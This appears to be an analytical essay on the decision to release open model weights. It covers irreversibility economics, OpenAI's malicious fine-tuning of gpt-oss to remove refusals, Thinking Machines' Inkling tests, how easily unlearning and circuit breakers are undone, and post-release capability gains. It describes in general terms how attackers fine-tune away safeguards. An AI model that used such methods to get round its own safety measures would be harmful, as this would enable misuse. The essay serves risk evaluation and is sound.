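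Precautions can be irreversible too, as economists studying climate change found early on. Kolstad noted in 1996 that a society that builds equipment to cut pollution and then learns the pollution was mostly harmless cannot immediately recover the money. In his model, the prospect of learning more was a reason to cut pollution less at first. Fisher concluded that uncertainty about the climate could support either earlier or later investment in controls.

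Kolstad's point has less force against withholding weights, because withholding them doesn't require the developer to build anything. But some benefits of an early release can't be recovered later. In the example, waiting is better than releasing the model untested only if a late release still brings at least 5.3 of the 10 it would have brought in the second period. If users have meanwhile settled on another model and the late release brings only 4, waiting is worth 3.8 and releasing untested is worth 5. How a rival's release changes the expected harm depends on the baseline.

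Testing keeps more of its value than waiting does when delay is harmful. In the example, publishing immediately after passing the imperfect 80% test is worth 14.3, which is more than waiting one period for perfect knowledge. Developers who worry about losing time therefore have a reason to start testing before training ends rather than skip it.

### When more information calls for less caution

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise linearly. Many decisions are more gradual, such as how much carbon dioxide a country emits, where the damage depends on the total. Epstein showed in 1980 that for such choices, the prospect of learning can raise or lower the amount chosen first, depending on how the value of the later choice responds to a change in beliefs.

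Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when it pushes towards caution. In their model, society consumes a product in two periods, and the harm in the second grows with the total it has consumed. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how harmful the product is. Better science has two opposing effects on how much society should consume at first:

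- Society expects to manage the problem better later, so it can afford to worry less now.
- Its future choices will swing more with the news, and a society that dislikes that uncertainty will hold back now as a precaution.

The answer depends on society's utility function $v$, which describes how much it values each level of consumption. Let $A = -v''/v'$ be its aversion to risk, and $P = -v'''/v''$ its prudence, meaning how strongly it saves when the future becomes less certain. In the cases the paper could settle, better information leads to lower consumption at first only if

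$$P \geq 2A.$$

For one common family of utility functions, this requires relative risk aversion to be below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

They then added irreversibility by forbidding society to reduce the stock of the harmful product faster than it decays naturally. The restriction always pushed towards caution, though sometimes not enough to outweigh the other effects. In one simulation where $P$ was greater than $2A$, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the restriction and from 10 to below 2 with it.

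Economists still disagree about how often other effects outweigh the irreversibility effect. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that conditions like $P \geq 2A$ are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases with little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, in which people are very unwilling to trade consumption between periods.

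Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result applies fairly directly to the decision to publish one model's weights, which is close to the simple case because the file is either public or it isn't. A government deciding how capable open-weight models may become over the next five years has a more gradual choice, with effects that accumulate from one release to the next, so the result alone doesn't prove that it should start slowly.

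### Has anyone applied this to AI releases?

Economists have built formal models of irreversible choices about AI, but none of those described here covers the decision to publish weights. The argument about open weights remains mostly informal.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can improve its product with cheap, reversible patches or with costly changes that are harder to undo. The model explains why AI companies alternate between quiet periods, runs of small updates and occasional large updates. It covers the company's value and reputation but not harm to the public.

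Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that can spread further but whose spread can't be reversed, using an AI company as their example. The company may not bear the full harm it causes and may know more than the regulator. They find that the policy with the best guaranteed result is to cap how far the technology can spread in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as it learns.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers regulators who cannot know in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. It finds that without a hard limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. This happens when a company is just hopeful enough to continue, but society, given the same information, would want it to stop. Such models of regulation fit published weights imperfectly, because a developer can slow the growth of a hosted service but cannot control how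 fast a file spreads after uploading it.

The gap between a developer's interests and society's matters in the two-period example too. Suppose the developer receives all the benefit of publishing but bears only a tenth of the harm. Catching a dangerous model then saves it a net loss of 10 rather than 280. The developer gains 0.4 from the test but loses 1.9 to false alarms, so it would ignore an alarm that everyone else would want it to obey. This is an argument for outside testers, or for rules, even if the developer is perfectly competent.

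*Beyond the Binary* is more typical of the debate on open weights. It warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, but does not estimate what waiting would gain or lose. The economics supports its call for demonstrated safety when the chance of serious harm is high enough and further study is likely to reveal it. The economics does not establish how high that chance is for any actual model.

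### What delay costs

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues against holding back open models. OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly on the grounds that it was weaker than the best closed models, and Meta had delayed its largest open model. According to the commentary, companies were forming an unspoken agreement to publish only models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed. If that continued, users would have to rent the most capable systems from a few firms.

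Some of these losses would be hard to make up later:

- **Research.** People adapt open-weight models on a large scale: the commentary counts more than 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. If a model arrives a year late, researchers do not get that year back.
- **Defence.** If a better open-weight model would have helped a small company find a security flaw this month, an attacker may exploit the flaw before next month's release.
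- **Competition.** Hosts gain customers while open developers wait, and those customers build their systems around the host's product. Legal rules can add to the advantage, because a company that controls its model can more easily comply with licensing and liability requirements.

The example understates the value of publishing the weights, because it assumes that publishing brings no more benefit than hosting the model. On that assumption, hosting without a test is worth 18 and publishing after a test is worth 14.3. If open weights brought a benefit of 12.1 per period instead of 10, the two options would be worth the same. So the extra benefits of openness don't have to be enormous to change the decision, but they do have to be real, and the developer has to test.

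People can also invoke precaution out of self-interest. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism. A company that sells access to a hosted model gains if regulators bar anyone from publishing a comparable one, whether or not the danger is real.

These are good reasons not to treat delay as harmless. They are weaker reasons to publish without testing, and the commentary doesn't use them that way. It concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw weights after discovering a dangerous capability. It also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written decision that takes account of foreseeable risks. It disagrees with the irreversibility standard mainly about what to do when the evidence is weak.

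The commentary holds that governments should restrict open models only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It describes risk as the product of probability, harm and confidence in the estimates. It also argues that the best models at the time gave criminals only a negligible advantage, and that others can still stop an attack, as when banks block payments or companies check orders for synthetic DNA. The AgentFlow results have since weakened the claim of negligible advantage for cybersecurity. The point about other defences still stands, so the example should count only the harm that those defences fail to prevent.

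The treatment of confidence is less convincing. An estimate of 5% already reflects doubt about whether the model is dangerous, so discounting it again for low confidence counts the same doubt twice. Low confidence supports releasing the model without further study only if no experiment could settle the question, because then waiting gains nothing and the developer has to decide using its current estimate. If experts disagree because nobody has run the right experiment, running it before an irreversible release could be very valuable.

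### Could open weights make later AI safer?

Some people who worry mainly about humans losing control of much more capable AI make another argument for accepting some risk. They acknowledge that publishing a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons could lead to many deaths. But published weights also let safety researchers outside the big companies retrain a model freely and study its internal workings, and let the public see what AI can do. If the danger from later systems is large enough, reducing it slightly could outweigh the deaths from misuse.

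Suppose, as a hypothetical, that releasing a model causes 200,000 deaths on average through misuse, but also lowers by one in 20,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The lower chance of catastrophe saves 400,000 lives on average, so the release prevents 200,000 more deaths than it causes. Someone who considered only misuse would withhold the model, which on these figures would lead to more deaths.

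But nobody can measure a change of one in 20,000 in the chance of a catastrophe. If the true figure were one in 80,000, the release would save 100,000 lives and cause 200,000 deaths. Open weights might even increase the later danger by helping more groups build powerful systems. Companies could also provide some of the research benefit by giving trusted outside researchers deeper access to closed models. The more access they give, the less safety research gains from publishing the weights.

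The argument also applies only to models below a certain level of capability. Publishing a model that can greatly speed up AI research, or copy itself and operate without human help, could add to the danger that the argument's supporters hope to reduce. They need good tests to tell when a model reaches that level, and an estimate of misuse to make the comparison. Someone can therefore support publishing a somewhat dangerous model and still want its developer to test it thoroughly.

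### When should testing stop?

Testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the chance of danger never reaches zero and a cautious developer can always find a reason for one more test. A developer who must wait until a model is certainly safe will never release it. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, makes the general objection that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so a principle that forbids all risk rules out every option.

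This is a decisive objection to precaution without a limit. Option value does set a limit, because it weighs the expected benefits of waiting and testing against their drawbacks. The developer should stop when the drawbacks of the next test would outweigh its expected benefit.

In the example, the chance of danger is 5% before testing. If the model passes the first test, the chance falls to about 1.2%, and publishing is worth 16.5. Waiting a whole period to learn the truth would be worth only 9.9, so the developer should not wait. An equally good, independent second test would still add 0.6 before its own costs, so the developer should run it if it is cheap and quick.

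A model that passes both tests has about a 0.26% chance of being dangerous. The benefit of detection from a third test would be 0.6, less than the loss of 2.0 from false alarms, so the developer should publish the model without it. With these numbers, caution justifies at most two tests. The justified number of tests would rise with the possible harm and fall with the loss from delay.

The developer should write down these estimates before testing begins, because it will be tempted to adjust them once it sees the results. A company eager to launch could lower its estimate of the harm after a worrying result, and an opponent of the release could keep demanding another test each time the model passes. A written record lets others see who changed the estimates and why, though it doesn't make them correct.

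The calculation also assumes that the second test can catch what the first one missed. If both teams use the same prompts and training examples, they will probably overlook the same danger, so passing the second test adds little evidence that the model is safe. The developer would learn more from one attempt using a different method of attack than from several repetitions of a test the model has already passed.

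## How do testers estimate what others could get out of the weights?

Google and Meta estimated the risks of their open-weight Gemma and Llama 3 models partly by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. These measurements help predict what ordinary users will see, but not what someone could do with a model after downloading the weights and training it to stop refusing.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how far a model's test score can fall below what others could get out of its weights. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI asked it detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts.

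OpenAI calls this further training malicious fine-tuning. It narrows the elicitation gap but may not close it, because testers have to guess which methods other people will use and how much they will spend.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of these tests, an attacker could train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests and to be better at a dangerous subject. OpenAI did both using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores.

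The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense for estimating marginal risk, because a group that could build its own equivalent would gain much less from downloading the weights.

Fine-tuning a model differs from building one in more than cost. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed rental price of \$2 an hour, that is \$4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. For an attacker near the top of OpenAI's range, the weights may therefore save more in expertise and failed experiments than in computing for the final training run.

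An attacker who can't train a language model can download a version that someone else has altered. This weakens an objection a developer might make, that testing for malicious fine-tuning exaggerates the threat because most malicious users know nothing about training language models.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the tuned model would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and whether the release would make the most dangerous capabilities of open-weight models more advanced. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats, beyond what they could do without it. The company tested biology and cybersecurity. It did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change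 that.

### Biology: near o3, slightly ahead of open rivals

OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its score on a general science test. It then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer biology questions, including ones about finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared this model with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. It also compared it with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

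| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
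| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% is the score experts would get by choosing their most common answer to each question, while the 36.4% is the score that the best fifth of 12 individual experts reached. The tuned model beat the experts on the long questions but fell short on both tests of laboratory errors. Its one-point lead over o3 is fragile. OpenAI tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss for the study, and in the OpenAI model card, which uses the release version, o3 is ahead on that test too.

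SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and manual probing, and found the tuned model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars could probably have obtained much of it. Taking the most common answer to each question from many copies of the model did not help.

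OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge during its original training by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biological sources. The halving had no obvious effect. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. A model can learn a fact from half as many documents, so this result is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that removing dangerous material works. But a developer can't assume that its filtering worked without testing the model.

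### Cybersecurity: little gain from more training

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and university level, and kept professional-level ones for the final test. The tuned model may have improved slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3.

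OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out several steps in the right order. No model completed any of them without hints.

Further training had less room to improve the model at hacking than at biology. The original model never refused hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Browsing hardly helped either. The tuned model did not try it 74% of the time and found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as spending too long on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. The model had already been trained extensively in such skills, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not improve them much.

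An attacker can also try the same task many times. OpenAI estimated how much this would help by fitting the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts, $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ describes how independent the attempts are. If $\alpha$ is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

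Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and the attacker wants to solve 75% of the challenges. The attacker needs 7 attempts if $\alpha = 1$, but 39 if $\alpha = 0.5$. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching publicly available code for flaws. Making them against a live system would be much riskier, because defenders might notice the failures.

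These results are specific to gpt-oss, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance. A model that manages its time and tools well might gain more from specialised training than gpt-oss did, or might need none, so a developer would have to repeat the test.

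### Why OpenAI combined the two standards

In the study, OpenAI looked for the model's worst-case capabilities, as the irreversibility standard recommends, and compared them with those of existing models, as the marginal-risk standard requires. It gave the comparison extra weight because it could not intervene after release.

The inability to intervene doesn't obviously make the comparison more important. It might, because without a host's controls to limit the harm, the decision depends more on whether attackers would gain anything they don't already have. But it is at least as good a reason to require a wide safety margin, and OpenAI did not state one.

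The tuned gpt-oss may have fallen only slightly short of the High threshold in biology. METR, which reviewed the methods, describes o3 as close to that threshold, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had also treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. A developer that wanted much more room for error before an irreversible release could have decided to wait based on the same results.

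OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below its High capability threshold and added little to what open models could already do. Since both findings supported release, the study does not show what the company would have done if they had conflicted. Its researchers warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level of capability even if no single release made a clear jump.

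### Which way the errors point

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models it compared it with, and it did not give them the same tools. Its researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates what the other models could do. The gap between measured and achievable performance is probably larger for those models than for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's measured lead is probably too big. On SecureBio's tests, DeepSeek R1 would have needed to gain only 3 to 5 points from similar treatment to catch up.

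This flaw therefore strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little. OpenAI also had a rough idea of what extra work on a rival model could achieve, because it tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which was apparently built by giving DeepSeek R1 a browser and possibly tuning it.

Other shortcomings make the findings less reassuring. OpenAI's training data was fairly small and left out some skills. It included many cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with a basic browser or terminal, although other researchers had found that harnesses that track progress and divide up the work improve results. OpenAI also tried having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and training it on successful solutions from another model, but neither added more than four percentage points. AgentFlow's later success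 with an open-weight model suggests that a much better harness could matter more.

OpenAI also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who collected similar documents and trained on them might give the model knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't.

All of these omissions could make the tuned model look further below High than it was. They affect the comparison with other models less, since better data or tools might help those models just as much. OpenAI's evidence is therefore stronger on marginal risk than on absolute risk.

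Some of the differences are also too small to measure confidently. If two equally capable models each answer 100 questions once and get about half right, chance alone could make their scores differ by up to about 14 points, at the usual 95% confidence level. Asking both models the same questions, repeating the runs and averaging several tests all narrow this range. Even so, OpenAI reports that some of its confidence intervals are several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, which makes it hard to tell whether two models are equal.

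Scores also leave out some things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how much it costs to run. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs only one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If two models solve the same number of tasks but a small group can afford the equipment to run only one of them, publishing that one could add risk that the scores don't show.

Most of the tests also use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that tests of dangerous capabilities should instead ask how a model changes a credible path to harm. It compares the path to a ladder. Each attacker starts with some rungs, AI adds others, and some are still missing. A model that spots errors in laboratory procedures may add an important rung, but whether an attacker can then cause harm depends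 on what else they lack.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. METR received an early draft of the study, details of the training tasks and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, including seven on elicitation and six on additional tests.

OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the advice. It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had made models seem more capable than they were, and retested all the models. It also added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and spelled out its assumptions about the attacker.

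According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The OpenAI model card gives a combined figure of 11 of 22 for all the reviewers. METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent and considers five of those implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. This mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, could have had a large influence on whether OpenAI called a model High. The company said it made a holistic judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

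Reviewers could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately, but outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold it was because the threshold is secret. The secrecy may be sensible, but it also prevents them from checking whether the safety margin was wide enough for an irreversible release.

OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It could not withdraw the weights after releasing them, so a slower test could have affected the decision only if the company had postponed the release.

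The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model and publishes the new weights. The start-up need not intend any harm, but an attacker could download its improved model and build on it.

METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a comparison between the draft and the published study because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

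### What Thinking Machines tested in 2026

Open-weight models had become much more capable by July 2026, when Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling. Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while gpt-oss-120b scored 24, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. OpenAI's reassuring results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about Inkling.

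Thinking Machines ran its own tests, commissioned outside ones and ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. Of the four outside organisations, FAR.AI tested whether the model helped with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The other two, Scale AI and Handshake AI, tested general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users.

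Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested variants of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond what other open-weight models already offered. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same kinds of test and reaches the same conclusion for a smaller model released two weeks later.

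Thinking Machines' method resembles OpenAI's, but its two model cards give much less detail. They show that the company considered modified weights, but they don't describe the assumed attacker or give scores for the altered variants. Readers therefore can't judge how hard the company tried or how close the results came to those of other models.

The safety scores in the Inkling card are for unmodified versions of Inkling and competing models. A model's scores can also differ widely between refusal tests. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model turns down harmful requests, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score 98.6% and Kimi K2.6 scores 99.8%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, where testers word harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, Inkling scores 78.0%, Kimi K2.6 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%.

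A customer choosing a model for a public chatbot would want to know about DeepSeek's low score. But the score doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most dangerous of the three in an attacker's hands, because anyone with the weights can train all three to stop refusing. After that, how dangerous each model is depends on its knowledge and skill.

| Models | Who ran the tests | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
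| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, with SecureBio for biology | Unmodified; trained not to refuse; trained further in biology or cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | OpenAI, for comparison | Unmodified, using jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past refusals |
| Inkling, Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines and outside testers | Unmodified; refusals suppressed; a fine-tuning study |
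| Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Thinking Machines, for comparison | Unmodified, in the published refusal scores |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that companies report results both with and without safeguards, since most report only one or the other. Testing without safeguards helps predict the worst case, and testing with them shows whether they work. For open weights, the results without safeguards are more important to the release decision, but the results with them still matter because many people will use the model unmodified.

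Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, even if it added no new ones. This question matters more for Inkling-Small, which scores 40 on the general index, one point below Inkling, but runs on far less equipment. In their compressed forms, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory, while Inkling-Small needs at least 180, which a single high-end processor can provide. Comparing scores alone would miss this difference. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of about the same size as Inkling-Small, also scores 40, so Inkling-Small may not have been the first to make that level of general ability so accessible.

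Outsiders can check some of this now that they have the weights. In August, Thinking Machines offered researchers up to \$50,000 each in credits for its fine-tuning service, and its suggested topics include measuring and forecasting risk (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A research group could use the credits to fine-tune Inkling and a rival model with the same data and effort. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model it compared with gpt-oss.

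## How much have models gained after their weights became public?

A safety margin has to cover whatever other people add to a model after its release, so its size should depend on how much they tend to add. Further training can remove the model's refusals or teach it new skills. People can also give the model better tools or more computation while it runs, without changing its weights.

These gains depend on one another, so measuring each separately can mislead. Suppose a model scores 0 out of 100 on a test about a dangerous subject because it refuses every question. Adding a browser leaves the score at 0. Removing the refusals raises it to 40, and doing both raises it to 55. A developer that tried the browser only on the refusing model would wrongly conclude that browsing was useless. Developers should therefore remove the refusals before measuring anything else.

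### How long do safeguards last?

Removing a model's refusals is usually the easiest way to get more out of it, because the model already has the knowledge. This accounted for much of the improvement in biology that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found in gpt-oss.

Some developers try to suppress dangerous knowledge in a model they have already trained, a method called unlearning. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. It also reports that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo edits to the way it represents concepts such as violence.

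In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If a safeguard is only a wrapper, an attacker doesn't need to teach the model the hidden ability, and a few examples may be enough to restore it. Developers can remove the safeguard themselves and measure that ability directly, so they shouldn't try to account for it with a wider margin.

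### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the full collection of documents and others on filtered versions.

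The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the collection. The milder version also ran a small classifier on the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, and the unfiltered model reached only about 50%, so the raw scores were a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers discarded questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also had the models judge each answer without seeing the others, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance.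 Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 training steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen.

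One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a user could disable it without meaning to. The same training did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can last after release, but the attack was small. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about \$100 at an assumed rental price of \$3 per processor-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of at least \$1 million. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained. A developer can't assume that a model a hundred times larger, trained on far more text, would be as hard to retrain.

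Filtering training data also does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, and more careful filtering would not change this. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because the abstracts contained the information they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

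A model helps an attacker less if the attacker has to find the right document than if they can just ask the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly. That argument is fair when one passage contains the answer, but weaker when the task requires combining many documents, which a more capable model may do much better than an amateur.

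Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Bengio and colleagues note that the coding ability that makes a model commercially valuable can also aid cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, but not if it leaves out material on programming.

### Same base model, two months later

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model, the product of initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. The scores below come from the company's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*.

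| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 4.6 | 28.3 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (an earlier version) | 81.0 | 88.2 | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | Z.ai |
| CyberGym (finding flaws in source code) | 77.2 | 84.5 | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | Z.ai |
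| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 1508 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. A margin of 10 points would have covered the improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and CyberGym, where GLM-5.2 already scored well, but would have fallen far short on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and ExploitBench. A developer that uses an easy test may therefore see a reassuringly small gain because the model has little room left to improve on it. The developer learns more about what later training could add from a hard test on which today's model scores almost nothing.

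Z.ai did not foresee how much the model would improve at hacking. It had added tasks on finding vulnerabilities and expected the model to get better at finding them, but the model also learned to plan whole attacks in several stages. It improved most on the tests closest to a complete attack. If Z.ai could not predict the results of its own training, a developer about to publish weights is unlikely to predict the results of training done by strangers.

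### How far can the scores be trusted?

Most of these figures come from Z.ai, which was promoting a product. Its model card describes the GLM-5.3 tests in more detail than the GLM-5.2 tests. GLM-5.2's score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also appears in Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, so the company may have reused an earlier result. If Z.ai tested the two models under different conditions, that could explain part of the difference in their scores.

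Outside measurements confirm that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2, but they don't confirm the most dramatic gains. Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 60 points on the August version of its general index, 7 more than GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 also cost more to run, at \$0.68 per task compared with \$0.44, so some of the improvement may come from the model doing more work on each task.

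ExploitBench gives credit for the stages of an attack that a model reaches, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 does not mean that it completed 54% of the attacks. Z.ai lists Kimi K3, another open-weight model, at 32.2 on the same test. Yet when the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 is clearly better at this than its predecessor, but its doubled score doesn't show that it completes twice as many attacks.

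Z.ai also reports 2,436 expert-reviewed vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects. This is stronger evidence of practical skill than a benchmark score. However, Z.ai's work with security teams began with GLM-5.2, and the total doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities only GLM-5.3 could have found.

### Could anyone else have done it?

Even if the scores are exactly right, they show how well a base model could perform after its own developer trained it further. An outsider would have started with several disadvantages.

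- **The starting point.** Z.ai's Hugging Face collection, *GLM-5.2*, contains the finished model and a compressed version, but no separate base model. An outsider would have to build on Z.ai's earlier post-training, which might help or get in the way.
- **The training tasks.** Z.ai used AI agents to build large numbers of realistic tasks and check that they were solvable, and it still needed a good deal of human work. Some tasks would take an experienced engineer several days. The company has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3.
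- **The engineering.** Z.ai's reinforcement-learning software, slime, is public. But SemiAnalysis notes that the company reported making this training more than 2.3 times faster through improvements to the whole system.

Z.ai is also a Hong Kong-listed company, and it "substantially scaled post-training" for this model, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026). A lone hacker could not do the same, but another large AI company or a government might.

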